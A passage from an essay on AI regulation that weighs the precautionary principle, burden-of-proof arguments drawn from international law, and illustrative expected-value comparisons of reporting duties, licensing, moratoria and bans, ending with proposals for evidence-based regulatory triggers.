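The principle is also harder to apply if stopping AI could contribute to a catastrophe. Suppose a pause lowers the chance of an AI disaster by one percentage point, but raises the chance of an equally deadly natural pandemic by 0.4 points because researchers lose a useful tool. The pause still helps, but by 0.6 points instead of one. If it raised the pandemic risk by 1.5 points, a rule that considered only AI disasters would still favor the pause and make people less safe. Supporters of precaution therefore have to estimate both effects, even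 if only roughly.

Some opponents of regulation make a similar mistake in reverse by treating the certainty of AI's benefits as decisive. The law professor John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, contrasts the "certainty of substantial benefits" from AI with the lack of consensus about existential risk. He would postpone regulation aimed at that risk until regulators know more. But in the example above, $100 billion of certain benefits is worth less than a 3 percent chance of preventing a $5 trillion loss. McGinnis's case for postponement depends on whether regulators will learn enough before the danger arrives.

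### Does international law shift the burden?

Druzin and colleagues argue that developers should have to prove their systems safe before selling them. They borrow a reason from Judge Christopher Weeramantry's dissent in a 1995 dispute over French nuclear tests. He thought it logical to put the burden of proof on the party creating the danger, because that party may hold most of the information about it.

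One precedent is the UN General Assembly's 1982 declaration that activities should not proceed where their potential adverse effects on nature "are not fully understood". Another is a 1992 treaty on the North-East Atlantic, which required states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea to report scientific results showing that the dumping would not endanger people or marine life.

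But Druzin and colleagues concede that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks sufficient international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice found that a precautionary approach to a river treaty between Argentina and Uruguay did not reverse the burden of proof. The Atlantic treaty shows that states can agree to shift the burden for a particular activity, but they have not done so for frontier AI. International law therefore does not yet require developers to prove that their models are safe.

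The argument about information is stronger than the legal one, though developers do not fully understand their own models either. It mainly supports requiring developers to test and disclose. Druzin and colleagues go further and would withhold approval until a product's potential adverse effects "are fully understood", a standard no general-purpose model could meet.

International courts have more firmly supported duties to investigate risks. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had violated people's rights by failing to seriously evaluate certain industrial risks and to inform the public. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised in 2011 that states must take precautions when there are "plausible indications of potential risks". If courts extended this reasoning to AI, a government that ignored a credible warning about a model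 would be easier to challenge than one that investigated and decided not to ban it.

### Should stricter measures need stronger evidence?

Many people in this debate could accept a graded standard, under which a government needs little evidence to require reports and much more to impose a permanent ban. The decision rule partly supports this standard. The table compares four alternative responses to the same $10 trillion catastrophe, again using invented figures.

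| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Better than nothing if *p* exceeds | Better than the row above if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | $1 billion | 5% | 0.2% | – |
| License | $40 billion | 40% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Ten-year moratorium | $100 billion | 50% | 2% | 6% |
| Permanent ban | $1 trillion | 60% | 17% | 90% |

At a probability of 3 percent, the moratorium is better than doing nothing, with an expected net benefit of $50 billion. The license has an expected net benefit of $80 billion because it removes most of the same risk for less than half the cost. Supporters of a stricter measure therefore need to show not only that the danger is serious, but also that the measure's extra protection is worth its extra cost.

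The order depends on how well each measure works. If regulators could not tell safe models from dangerous ones, a license might remove only 5 percent of the risk, and the moratorium would be the better choice at 3 percent. Some supporters of a ban on superintelligence think something similar, that no test could show such a system was safe and a license would therefore give false comfort. A ban limited to systems that nobody has built would also cost less at first than one covering models already in use.

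The evidence required for a measure should depend on how long it lasts as well as how much it restricts. A standard that considered only the degree of restriction would wrongly rule out short emergency orders based on incomplete evidence.

A more practical objection is that reporting first and banning last takes time. Bommasani and colleagues note that Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the United States did not require belts in new cars until 1968. They think society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI. If a dangerous ability appears suddenly, a government that has just begun collecting reports may have no stronger measure ready.

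A government could decide in advance which findings would trigger which measures. Bommasani and Arora's group called for such a blueprint in 2024, so that people who disagree about the future can still agree on what to do if certain evidence appears. Casper and colleagues call the group's milestones "unworkably vague", and a useful trigger would have to be specific. For example, a legislature could require a license once independent trials showed, at 95 percent confidence, that a model made beginners at least 1.5 times as likely to complete the laboratory steps for producing a virus. Skeptics could accept this because they expect the trials to find no such effect, and if the trials did find one, people who fear the worst would get a license requirement without another political fight.

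Developers could avoid the trigger by not testing, so the law could require the tests and apply the stricter rule to any developer that refuses them.
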